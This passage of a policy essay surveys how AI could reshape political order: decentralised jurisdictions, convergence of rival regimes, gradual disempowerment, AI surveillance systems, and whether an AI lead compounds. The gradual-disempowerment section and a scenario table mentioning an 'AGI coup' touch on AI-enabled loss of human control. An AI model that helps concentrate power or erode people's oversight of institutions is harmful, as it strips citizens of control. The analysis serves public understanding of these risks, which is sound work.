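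Towns and online groups could defend themselves by sharing software fixes, warnings of attacks and vaccine designs, much as Buterin proposes. They would find it harder to share an army, because each town could benefit from its neighbours' spending without paying for the army itself. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued in its essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that small opt-in jurisdictions would be open to conquest. To survive, he argued, they would have to merge with their neighbours, harmonise their laws and sign treaties with their remaining enemies, and would end up looking much like the nation-states they had meant to replace.

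Someone must also be able to sign an agreement on behalf of a decentralised order. A company can sign for a zone, and a federation can send delegates whose signatures bind the members that ratify the deal. An online community can vote, but a foreign government will want a legal person to hold responsible. Wyoming has let blockchain-run organisations register as limited liability companies since 2021, but this solution still relies on a state's law.

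Members could enforce the agreement by paying deposits into a program that releases the money only if they comply, or by expelling cheaters. Neither would stop a member who thought cheating was worth more than the deposit. The freedom to leave, which protects members from bad leaders, also lets them abandon the community's promises. If a community split as Vitalia did, a foreign government would need a new deal with at least one half.

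Buterin acknowledges that decentralised groups are bad at punishing people. When he advised a charitable fund that used quadratic funding, he noticed that a wholly neutral system would fund both sides of a war. He suggested letting people give money to reduce a project's share, and many of them hated the idea. He wrote that even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. For the most dangerous AI, his proposed weekly chip permissions would avoid the need for thousands of signatures, but three international bodies would sign them and chipmakers and inspectors would enforce them, so a decentralised regime would have to accept a decision made by others.

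### Hammond's two bad endings

Hammond, a former anarchist, worries mainly about what happens to free societies when everyone has powerful AI. He asks readers to imagine that cheap glasses suddenly let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, line their walls with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not just agree to leave the glasses at home, because each person would gain by breaking the agreement. Hammond thinks AI resembles the glasses, since it can already identify people by their walk or work out what they type from the sound of the keys.

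Few people would use such powers to kill, but those few may be enough to change the rules for everyone. Nineteen hijackers changed airport security around the world in 2001. Hammond expects cheap AI to make many more places operate like airports, with cameras and checks at the door. One possible outcome is an "AI Leviathan", a state that restores order by watching everyone.

The other is collapse, which Hammond describes in a scenario where the American government hardly reforms. People use AI to file so many lawsuits that the courts cannot cope, and disputes move to private AI judges. AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, so revenue falls. Families leave public schools, neighbourhoods buy their own drones, and by the 2040s cities have become company towns with checkpoints. People outside them risk attack by militias. Abroad, countries have become police states or monarchies,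 failed states, or open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. Strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

Authoritarian and democratic states might see a decentralised neighbour as territory to take or a danger to contain. The neighbour's weakness could also change democracies from within. Hammond thinks governments will be tempted to impose totalitarian controls once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. He later developed this argument with Bullock and colleagues, using the idea of the narrow corridor.

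Hammond describes his scenario as "informed speculation" and does not think the path is fixed. He supports it with one small historical example. Within about five years, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York City fell from roughly 90% to 10%, and control of the business passed from a public commission to private platforms. But when Uber entered Taiwan, the public reached an agreement on how to regulate it. Institutions can sometimes adapt faster than his default scenario allows, at least when only one industry is changing at a time.

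Hammond and Buterin are closer than they first appear. Both reject a general halt to AI. Hammond writes that speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope of avoiding the surveillance state, and Buterin rejects the wearable "freedom tags" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once imagined as a safeguard against catastrophe. They differ over how quickly to release powerful models. Hammond fears that open-source enthusiasts will bring about the surveillance state they dread if everyone gets the means of attack before defences are ready. Buterin is more afraid that whoever controls access to the models will never give up that control.

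### Whether companies would rule instead

When a state loses power, the owners of data centres may gain it. Hammond expects this in his scenario, where large corporations become as powerful as today's states. He points out that a private company does not have to respect people's rights as a government does, and that people already let casinos track how much they drink and employers monitor their work. *Silicon Sovereigns* raises a similar concern about companies' power over AI today. Próspera is an example of a project for more freedom taking the form of a company town.

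Srinivasan argues that founders will compete for residents, so one who governs badly will lose them to another, just as a shop loses customers. This works reasonably well for a young programmer with a laptop and a passport that makes moving easy. It helps a family less if they have a house, a school and elderly parents nearby. It also helps everyone less if every town rents its AI from the same two suppliers.

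Buterin agrees that big companies are part of the problem. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* he describes a society with too little between the individual and very large organisations, and he wants groups in the middle that pursue something other than growth. He wants people to run open-source assistants on their own machines and public funding to pay for shared tools. *d/acc* also suggests a kind of tax on control, under which developers could either build things they don't control or keep control and let society use part of it for public purposes. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. Only the tax would directly restrain a company that already dominates, and a government would have to collect it.

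Tang and Weyl's answer is the simplest because it keeps the state. If citizens can agree on rules for Uber or scam advertisements, their legislature can impose them. This works only while the legislature has more power than the companies it regulates.

*Introducing AI Futures*, from OpenAI, one of the companies in question, also warns that people could lose control of their lives while they still vote. It cites James Madison's view that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on power, would not prevent tyranny. It adds that America's founders preferred balancing one power against another to radical decentralisation. By that standard, a town needs some means of resisting its AI supplier, such as its own chips and an open-weight model.

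## The case that rival regimes grow alike

Some writers expect rival regimes to converge, or become more alike in how they govern, whereas plans for a democratic lead, mutual deterrence or self-governing towns all assume that regimes will stay different. In the 1960s, economists forecast a similar convergence between capitalism and communism, and we can now compare that forecast with what happened.

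### Capitalism and communism

In *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1961) wanted to discuss communist and Western economies without ideology. According to Kol (1990), in *De actualiteit van de convergentietheorie*, he compared the size of their public sectors, how freely firms chose what to produce, how much the state planned, and how many prices it fixed. Communist planners had accepted that they needed managers, money and interest, and had stopped aiming for self-sufficiency. Western governments had grown, restricted competition and fixed some farm prices. Tinbergen concluded that the systems were approaching each other, though they might never become identical.

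John Kenneth Galbraith (2007), in *The New Industrial State*, first published in 1967, thought technology would make rival regimes grow alike whatever anyone believed. A company that designs a new car spends heavily for a long time before it sells one. It can't leave prices and demand to chance, so it tries to control both, and it wants the state to share the cost of research and keep consumers spending. Galbraith concluded that the American economy was already largely planned, and he saw "a broad convergence between industrial systems".

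Others expected politics to follow. *Political Power* (Brzezinski and Huntington, 1964) sets out this hopeful argument before attacking it. On this view, factory life would give Russians and Americans similar habits, and specialists would demand the freedom to use their knowledge. Once people were well off, they would no longer need a party to make them sacrifice for industry. The economist Walt Rostow called communism a "disease of the transition".

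Brzezinski and Huntington replied that the Nazis had controlled Essen even though its industry was much like Detroit's. Poland and Hungary were less industrial than East Germany and Czechoslovakia but had milder governments. They thought the order of events mattered more than the level of industry. Americans had political freedom before they became rich, whereas the Soviet Communist Party had built the country's industry and destroyed independent groups as it did so. They also noted that in both the communist and the Western theories, the other side did most of the converging. They expected the two systems to keep evolving separately, with more central management in America and less terror, but no less party control, in the Soviet Union.

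In 1980 Tinbergen called his own theory of little practical interest, because military confrontation had pushed the argument aside. He took it up again in 1989, when he saw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms as a chance for the two ideologies to move closer. He expected Eastern Europe to choose a democratic socialism like Sweden's. Most of it chose capitalism instead, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so one system largely absorbed the other. Meanwhile, the United States moved away from the middle ground between them by weakening its unions, cutting back its welfare state and letting finance become dominant, changes that James K. Galbraith, John Kenneth's son, later pointed out.

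Brzezinski and Huntington were right that industry does not dictate politics. But they also thought the American and Soviet systems were too successful to change drastically, and the Soviet system collapsed 27 years later. China is better evidence for their first claim, because it adopted markets and private companies, grew much richer and kept one-party rule.

They also argued that computers would make central administration easier and might strengthen the Soviet leadership. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained in October 1964 that they had not asked whether computers might also help an elite control the United States. People who expect AI to make regimes converge are asking much the same question.

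### What regimes might converge on

All regimes might adopt authoritarian practices, such as watching everyone and detaining people before they can protest. A democracy can do these things and still hold elections.

Rival regimes might instead become technocracies, in which experts, and later AI systems, make decisions that voters or party leaders merely approve. Brzezinski and Huntington saw an early version in 1960s France, where a small circle of experts used computers to help plan the economy while the public kept its civil liberties. They thought this arrangement might appeal to young Soviet officials.

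Or authoritarian rulers might accept liberal constraints, including independent courts and open criticism, as the optimists of the 1960s hoped. Observers can easily mistake technocracy for such a change. Brzezinski and Huntington compared the Soviet bureaucracy to the Ford Motor Company, which had changed a great deal since Henry Ford ran it as a personal autocracy but had not become a democracy. A one-party state could likewise give its leaders fixed terms and orderly procedures without giving ordinary people a way to remove them.

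Rivalry seems more likely to spread surveillance and technocracy than liberal constraints. If one country's automated army or ministries work better, others have a reason to copy them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state could fall behind if it keeps people in charge of defence, economic development or regulation while a rival gives AI more power.

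Fear of rivals can also change how a government treats its own people. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, describe a study of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore by Zhenyu Wang. Where leaders saw stronger foreign competition in technology, their governments invested more in AI systems that served both domestic administration and prestige abroad. These included predictive policing and software for taxes and welfare. Once officials describe AI as a race, they also begin to consider security when deciding what to fund and how to oversee it. Four countries are too few to prove that rivalry was the cause, but all four hold elections, so the pattern is not limited to one-party states.

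The same fear draws governments and AI companies together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" in the United States, made up of a few large companies, their financiers and government agencies. The government regards it as essential to staying ahead militarily. In China, the state puts vast resources into AI research, partly for the armed forces.

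### Why every government might need its people less

Von Knebel asks what would happen to democracy if rulers no longer needed soldiers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues ask the same about every kind of government, because they suspect that the need for soldiers and workers restrains governments more than elections do. They say this need is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.

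The need can also change a regime over time. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were still autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped them become democracies about two generations later.

AI could make governments less dependent on their people. Most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens, and pay for work makes up about 60% of American national income. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from AI profits instead, and a government would lose little by neglecting its schools. AI that drafted and applied the law could also make it too complicated for people to use without AI of their own. If police and soldiers were automated as well, neither a democracy nor an autocracy would have much need of its people, so on this argument the two would tend to converge.

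This can happen without a dictator planning it. A tax office might automate because software is cheaper and less corrupt than clerks, and a general might automate because a foreign army has. A company might lobby against rules that would reduce its profits. Each choice makes sense to the person making it, and anyone who holds out risks losing to someone who doesn't.

People could lose their influence even if no AI seized power and every system did what its user asked, because institutions would no longer have much reason to listen to them. A parliament might go on voting while its members asked AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. By the same reasoning, a dictator who relied on AI reports he could not check might lose control along with his subjects. The two countries would keep their different constitutions, but nobody's wishes would have much effect on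 either government.

A decentralised regime could also stop listening to its members. Its towns and networks listen because they need the members' work and money. A network that got its income from AI could let unhappy members leave and carry on without them.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. People would depend on the state for everything they had, while the state would need very little from them.

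Jedlička objects that this account treats people as onlookers, because each feedback loop in it makes the danger worse and none sets off resistance that might slow it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

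These examples only partly support Jedlička, who accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where automation leads, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while governments and companies still depend on the people resisting.

### Six systems in six countries

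Convergence on authoritarian practice is easier to check today, because police forces and armies already use AI. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems across ten stages, from the original idea through testing and launch to the eventual outcome. They used investigative reports, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and official statements. They had expected the features that help authoritarian rule to differ a good deal between regimes.

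| System | Where | Use | Problem with its control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading car number plates | Police often give vague reasons for their searches |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion under a patchwork of guidance |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
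| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying supposed security threats | It explicitly targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police have used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues found that both democratic and authoritarian governments merged records collected for other purposes, left gaps in the law and relied on human checks that users could skip. The systems did not have to be advanced. In Xinjiang, cameras and data collection were sophisticated, but detentions were based on simple rules.

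The American cameras are also relevant to decentralised regimes, because businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data. Informal sharing has helped federal agencies get round state laws. With so many owners, no single body can easily close the network down, and it is hard to say who is responsible for abuse. A society could therefore end up under heavy surveillance without a central ruler who wanted it.

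The comparison has important limits. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, policing and similar work, so they were likely to find features that help repression. They did not assess features that restrain it, and set aside differences in scale and impact. A camera that records number plates and a platform that helps send people to detention camps can share a design flaw but do very different amounts of harm. Israel used Lavender on people who had no vote in its elections, so its use there is weak evidence of how a democracy treats its own voters.

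The systems' fates differed more than their designs. Amsterdam formally shut down SlimmeCheck after bias audits, and its officials cited tests in which the system did worse than the existing method. According to unconfirmed reports, Israel has stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure. The other four systems, including those in the United States and Britain, are still expanding, so democracy made it possible to stop a system but did not make it usual.

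China and the United States have also grown more alike in how they regulate AI. Wu's December 2025 article *Techno-Federalism* finds that American states have taken the lead in regulating AI while the federal government holds back. China is more centralised, but its local governments have played a large part in testing and carrying out AI policy. Wu calls this a partial convergence on fragmented regulation and attributes it to the technology industry. In both countries, companies act as regulators alongside central and local government, and they take advantage of differences between jurisdictions. As security becomes more important, companies also take on a geopolitical role.

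This is convergence in how the two countries govern companies. It does not mean Chinese people are gaining a way to remove the Communist Party, and Wu accepts that institutional differences remain. An American state can sue the federal government, whereas a Chinese province has only as much freedom as Beijing allows.

Global ratings show a trend towards authoritarian rule. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that surveys experts on each country, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. By its measure, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. The American organisation Freedom House found that political rights and civil liberties had worsened in 60 countries during 2024 and improved in 34.

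Neither count shows that AI was responsible. Freedom House has recorded a decline in global freedom every year since 2006, and that decline began long before governments had today's AI. A general decline also does not prove convergence, because the gap between autocracies and democracies stays the same if both become less free at the same rate.

### The same tools under different constraints

Two police forces can buy the same camera and face very different consequences for misusing it. In a working democracy, a journalist can report the misuse, a judge can forbid it and voters can dismiss the officials responsible. Buying the technology neither creates these constraints nor automatically removes them.

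Recent disputes between governments and AI companies show that such constraints are under pressure but partly survive. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, Anthropic also refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

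A Chinese company is much less able to refuse its government than a company in a democracy. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party controls the courts. But refusal is a weak protection in a democracy too, because the government can punish the company or find another supplier.

Comparative studies also find that governments want different things from AI. In one study, described by Zhang and colleagues, American policy stressed the danger of too little innovation, European policy a lack of public trust, and Chinese policy the risk of instability. Another study examined 34 policy documents from 13 countries on the "metaverse", meaning shared virtual worlds. It grouped the United States with China as builders of leading technology and classed the European Union as a cautious regulator. On the metaverse, at least, the United States had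 more in common with its authoritarian rival than with its European allies.

The differences may be shrinking. In their study of American, European and Chinese policy, Zhang and colleagues also found that regulators had become more lenient after 2024 to encourage innovation, a change they link to competition and security fears. They think governments borrow from each other selectively, with rights-based systems giving more weight to competitiveness and centralised ones delegating some decisions. They do not expect a single global model to emerge.

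Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths because their institutions have long histories. The European Union's protections for workers might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, and the Communist Party could slow the use of AI or control what people hear about it. These differences are a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would come everywhere at the same speed, but a weaker reason to think that any country would escape it, since Europe's protections also depend on voters and workers whom the state cannot ignore. Comparing present-day governments cannot settle the matter, because all of them still need their people.

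### Whether like regimes would be more peaceful

Many people in the 1960s wanted to believe in convergence because they thought it was the only hope of peace. Brzezinski and Huntington answered that communism had not prevented bitter hostility between China and the Soviet Union, and that most European wars had been between countries with very similar societies and governments. They thought a communist America and a communist Russia would probably compete even harder than China and Russia did. Five years after their book appeared, Chinese and Soviet troops fought each other on their border.

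Rival regimes can come to fear each other because they behave alike. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of how China and the United States control the movement of data across borders. Each government meant its controls as a defence, but the other saw them as hostile and retaliated. This security dilemma arose because both governments were doing the same thing.

The effect on peace would also depend on what the regimes converged on. If democracies took up authoritarian practices, their leaders might no longer answer to the voters and critics who now make war politically risky. If both sides became technocracies and relied on similar AI advisers, each might find the other easier to predict, but both might make the same mistake in a crisis. Convergence on liberal constraints offers more hope, because established democracies have rarely fought one another, but there is little sign of such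 convergence now.

Brzezinski and Huntington found some comfort in the history. If peace does not depend on countries being alike, countries can have peace while they still differ.

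## Whether a lead in AI lasts

A country whose lead in AI lasts can eventually set the terms for countries with other kinds of government. People who want democracies to stay ahead hope that democracies will be the ones to do this. If rivals catch up within months, the leader has to live with them and bargain, even if it objects to how they govern.

Whether people expect a lead in AI to last affects what they want governments to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race driven by this expectation would itself endanger the United States.

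Analysts measure the lead in AI models in months. A lead that short would shape the world for decades only if it produced a larger advantage, such as a much bigger economy.

### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines that possibility. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would then still be eight times as large a century from now.

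AGI could break the pattern. An economy could use its output to make more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, and these would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

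Suppose that k is 0.0001 and the world consists of two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40. After 100 years their outputs are 150 and 67. After 150 years they are 600 and 100, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 86%. It reaches 99% only about 16 years later. By then the smaller bloc's output has roughly tripled, but it is only 1% of the world total. Soon afterwards the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so it can describe growth only until shortages of energy or materials slow it.

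Davidson's argument fails unless AGI speeds up growth a lot, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect it to. Davidson also addresses four objections that would apply even if those economists were wrong.

The two blocs in the example do not trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it went alone and everyone else traded, then by the same equation the others' output would grow from 75 to 300 in a century and the United States' from 25 to 33, reducing its share to a tenth. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to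 everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the largest economy, and if output later doubled every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

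Davidson thinks copying is a much stronger objection. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart, steal it or learn from published results. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. American AI might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

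To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. That would be especially hard in a democracy, where the companies can lobby and voters may object to becoming poorer just to keep other democracies behind. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might manage it, because obedient AI would run the government and much of the economy for them. An alliance of democracies might also manage it if it blocked sales only to authoritarian rivals.

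The last objection is that a bloc formed to outgrow others could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

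Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The most likely way would be for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips. Expanding into space could then make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that had 90% of the world economy when it took control of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage even after everyone else had learned all its technology.

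A single company might conceivably do the same. Davidson supposes that it buys $1 trillion worth of robots and factories, which double every month. After nine months they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this unlikely, since the company would need a monopoly on the best AI and a government that did not intervene.

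### Whether copying could keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson makes copying look too easy. Engineers may need months to reverse-engineer a rival's product and set up their own production. If AI made the leader progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. Spying would also become harder, because once AI does the research, there may be no human researchers who know the secrets and might sell them.

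Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. Their AI would start with clues, such as a finished product, so it should copy at least as quickly as the leader's AI invents. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries whose AI is about as good as the leader's, but said that AI six months behind would be far worse during such a rapid advance. Davidson agreed that copying might be too slow for a while, but said that software improvements must eventually run out, and that followers would soon afterwards have AI nearly as good as the leader's.

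The importance of a lead depends on how much the leader can build before others catch up. If robots and factories double every year, a leader with a six-month head start in AI will have hardly begun to use it when the others catch up. If they double every few weeks, the leader could have most of the world's industry by then. Kokotajlo thinks this faster growth is quite possible, while Davidson doubts that factories could multiply so quickly so soon.

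Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much power existing companies would have. Davidson expects ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answers that a company with superintelligence could buy ASML, lure away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson thinks rebuilding what ASML has would still take many months.

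Even if Kokotajlo is right about growth, Fearon's point about nuclear deterrence still applies, so the leader's wealth would buy more influence over countries without nuclear weapons than over those with them.

### Decisive economic advantage

Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks whether a lead could also become permanent through ordinary investment and use. A country has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that a rival can no longer catch up.

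Sytsma models a leader and a follower and tracks four gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely each economy uses it, how much computing hardware they have, and how much other capital they have. On its own, a gap usually shrinks as the follower copies technology, adopts AI and builds up capital. If the technology gap shrinks at 14% a year, for example, it halves in about five years. But a lead in one area also helps the leader in the others. Better AI gets more use, and more use gives developers experience that helps them improve it. Wider use also raises income, which pays for more hardware and so allows still more use.

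The lead can keep growing in three ways. One is that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the technology gap grows by itself. In the model, any such growth stops the follower from catching up.

The second is what Sytsma calls a flywheel, which can work even if the technology gap would shrink by itself. Let β be how much wider use speeds up a country's technology, and ρ how much better technology speeds up its use. Let d and s be the rates at which the technology gap and the usage gap shrink by themselves. If hardware is plentiful, the lead keeps growing when

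βρ > ds

In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9, and d and s, the rates at which the two gaps shrink, are both 0.2. The lead lasts because βρ is 0.81 and ds is 0.04. In another example, where progress in AI has stalled, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and d and s are both 0.25. The follower then catches up, because βρ is 0.005 and ds is about 0.06.

The third way applies when a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each side can use. Let μ be how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and g the rate at which the hardware gap shrinks by itself. If investment responds quickly, the lead keeps growing when

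βμ > d(g − μ)

A chip shortage can protect the leader's position if the leader can still afford enough chips and the follower can't. A decentralised regime would be especially vulnerable in a shortage, because nobody could make its members pool their money to build data centres.

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, and there is no historical evidence on β or ρ. Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each run covered 20 years and began with a head start of between three months and two years. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half, and the table averages the two halves.

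| Head start | Follower catches up | Lead keeps growing but stays below 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times as rich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made the leader's dominance more extreme but barely changed how often the follower caught up. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to become 100 times as rich in 20 years. In the middle column's runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, but Sytsma counts these runs as decisive because the gap was still widening.

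The figures in the last column depend heavily on how many runs include self-reinforcing AI research. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had such research built in. The leader became 100 times as rich in 2,024 runs, and 1,942 of these had self-reinforcing research. This outcome occurred in roughly 78% of the runs with such research and 5% of the runs without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcing research a 10% chance but accepted the rest of the model would expect 100-fold dominance about 13% of the time instead of 51%. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what would cause dominance than about how likely it is.

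### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and slow its construction of data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it would try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

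When AI research reinforced itself, strong denial prevented 100-fold dominance in only 12% of cases and otherwise delayed it by little more than a year. Without self-reinforcing research, strong denial prevented it in 93% of cases and weak denial in 30%, though only about 80 runs lacked such research. Containment succeeded in at most 19% of cases without self-reinforcing research and less than 1% with it.

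Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing research, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, while weak denial often failed. Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. In 2026 the United States, which leads, and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so the United States can deny China far more than China can deny the United States.

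The model has no third countries, alliances or wars, and it measures income, not military power. Sytsma assumes that AGI can do any job a person can do and reliably does what its owners want. In a version where AI replaces people less completely, a decisive advantage is still possible, but its timing changes. The model also fixes the strength of each feedback for 20 years, but in reality a follower might copy faster as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that faster copying would turn some of the endless divergence into a very large but finite gap.

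### One developer or several

The number of countries or companies that can build AGI also affects who gains from a lead. The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert interviews and describes eight scenarios.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
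| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several developers race closely | A coalition of democracies leads | A second Cold War | A "wild frontier" | A halt |
| One developer leads | A return to the American dominance of the 1990s | Chinese dominance | An "AGI coup" | War |

Having one developer makes the outcome more lopsided without favouring any particular kind of regime, because either the United States or China could end up dominant. With several developers, the outcome depends more on what happens after they succeed. In the scenario where democracies lead, companies in China also build AGI, but the United States and its allies jointly restrict chips and deploy AI faster. In the second Cold War scenario, AI erases the United States' clear economic and military edge over China. If the technology spreads widely enough, non-state groups could gain power at the expense of both countries.

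Pavel and colleagues chose extreme outcomes to make policymakers think and did not try to estimate which was most likely. They also question whether being first would bring much advantage. A country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits, unless it lacks the computing power to use what it copies.

### The gap at the end of 2026

So far, Chinese companies have followed quickly. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95.

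Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts their lag in hacking and computer security at six to seven months. Public tests may also understate the lag, because developers can see them in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

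These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, since some open-weight models are American, and Chinese companies may have better unpublished models. Still, the figures are evidence against a lasting lead in the models themselves. If the leader were pulling away, its followers would fall further behind with each release, but the public record shows them staying a few months behind.

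The gap in ability can grow, though, even if the lag in months stays the same. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that speed, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long. But Mozilla also found that the task length was doubling faster for open models than for closed ones, which suggests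 that open models were catching up.

Use may also improve closed models more than open ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. This is the step in Sytsma's flywheel where use improves the technology. Developers of open models see much less of how people use them when the models run on other people's machines.

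### Distillation

Chinese companies have partly kept up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and teaches its own model to give similar answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*

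Sources disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese developers. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

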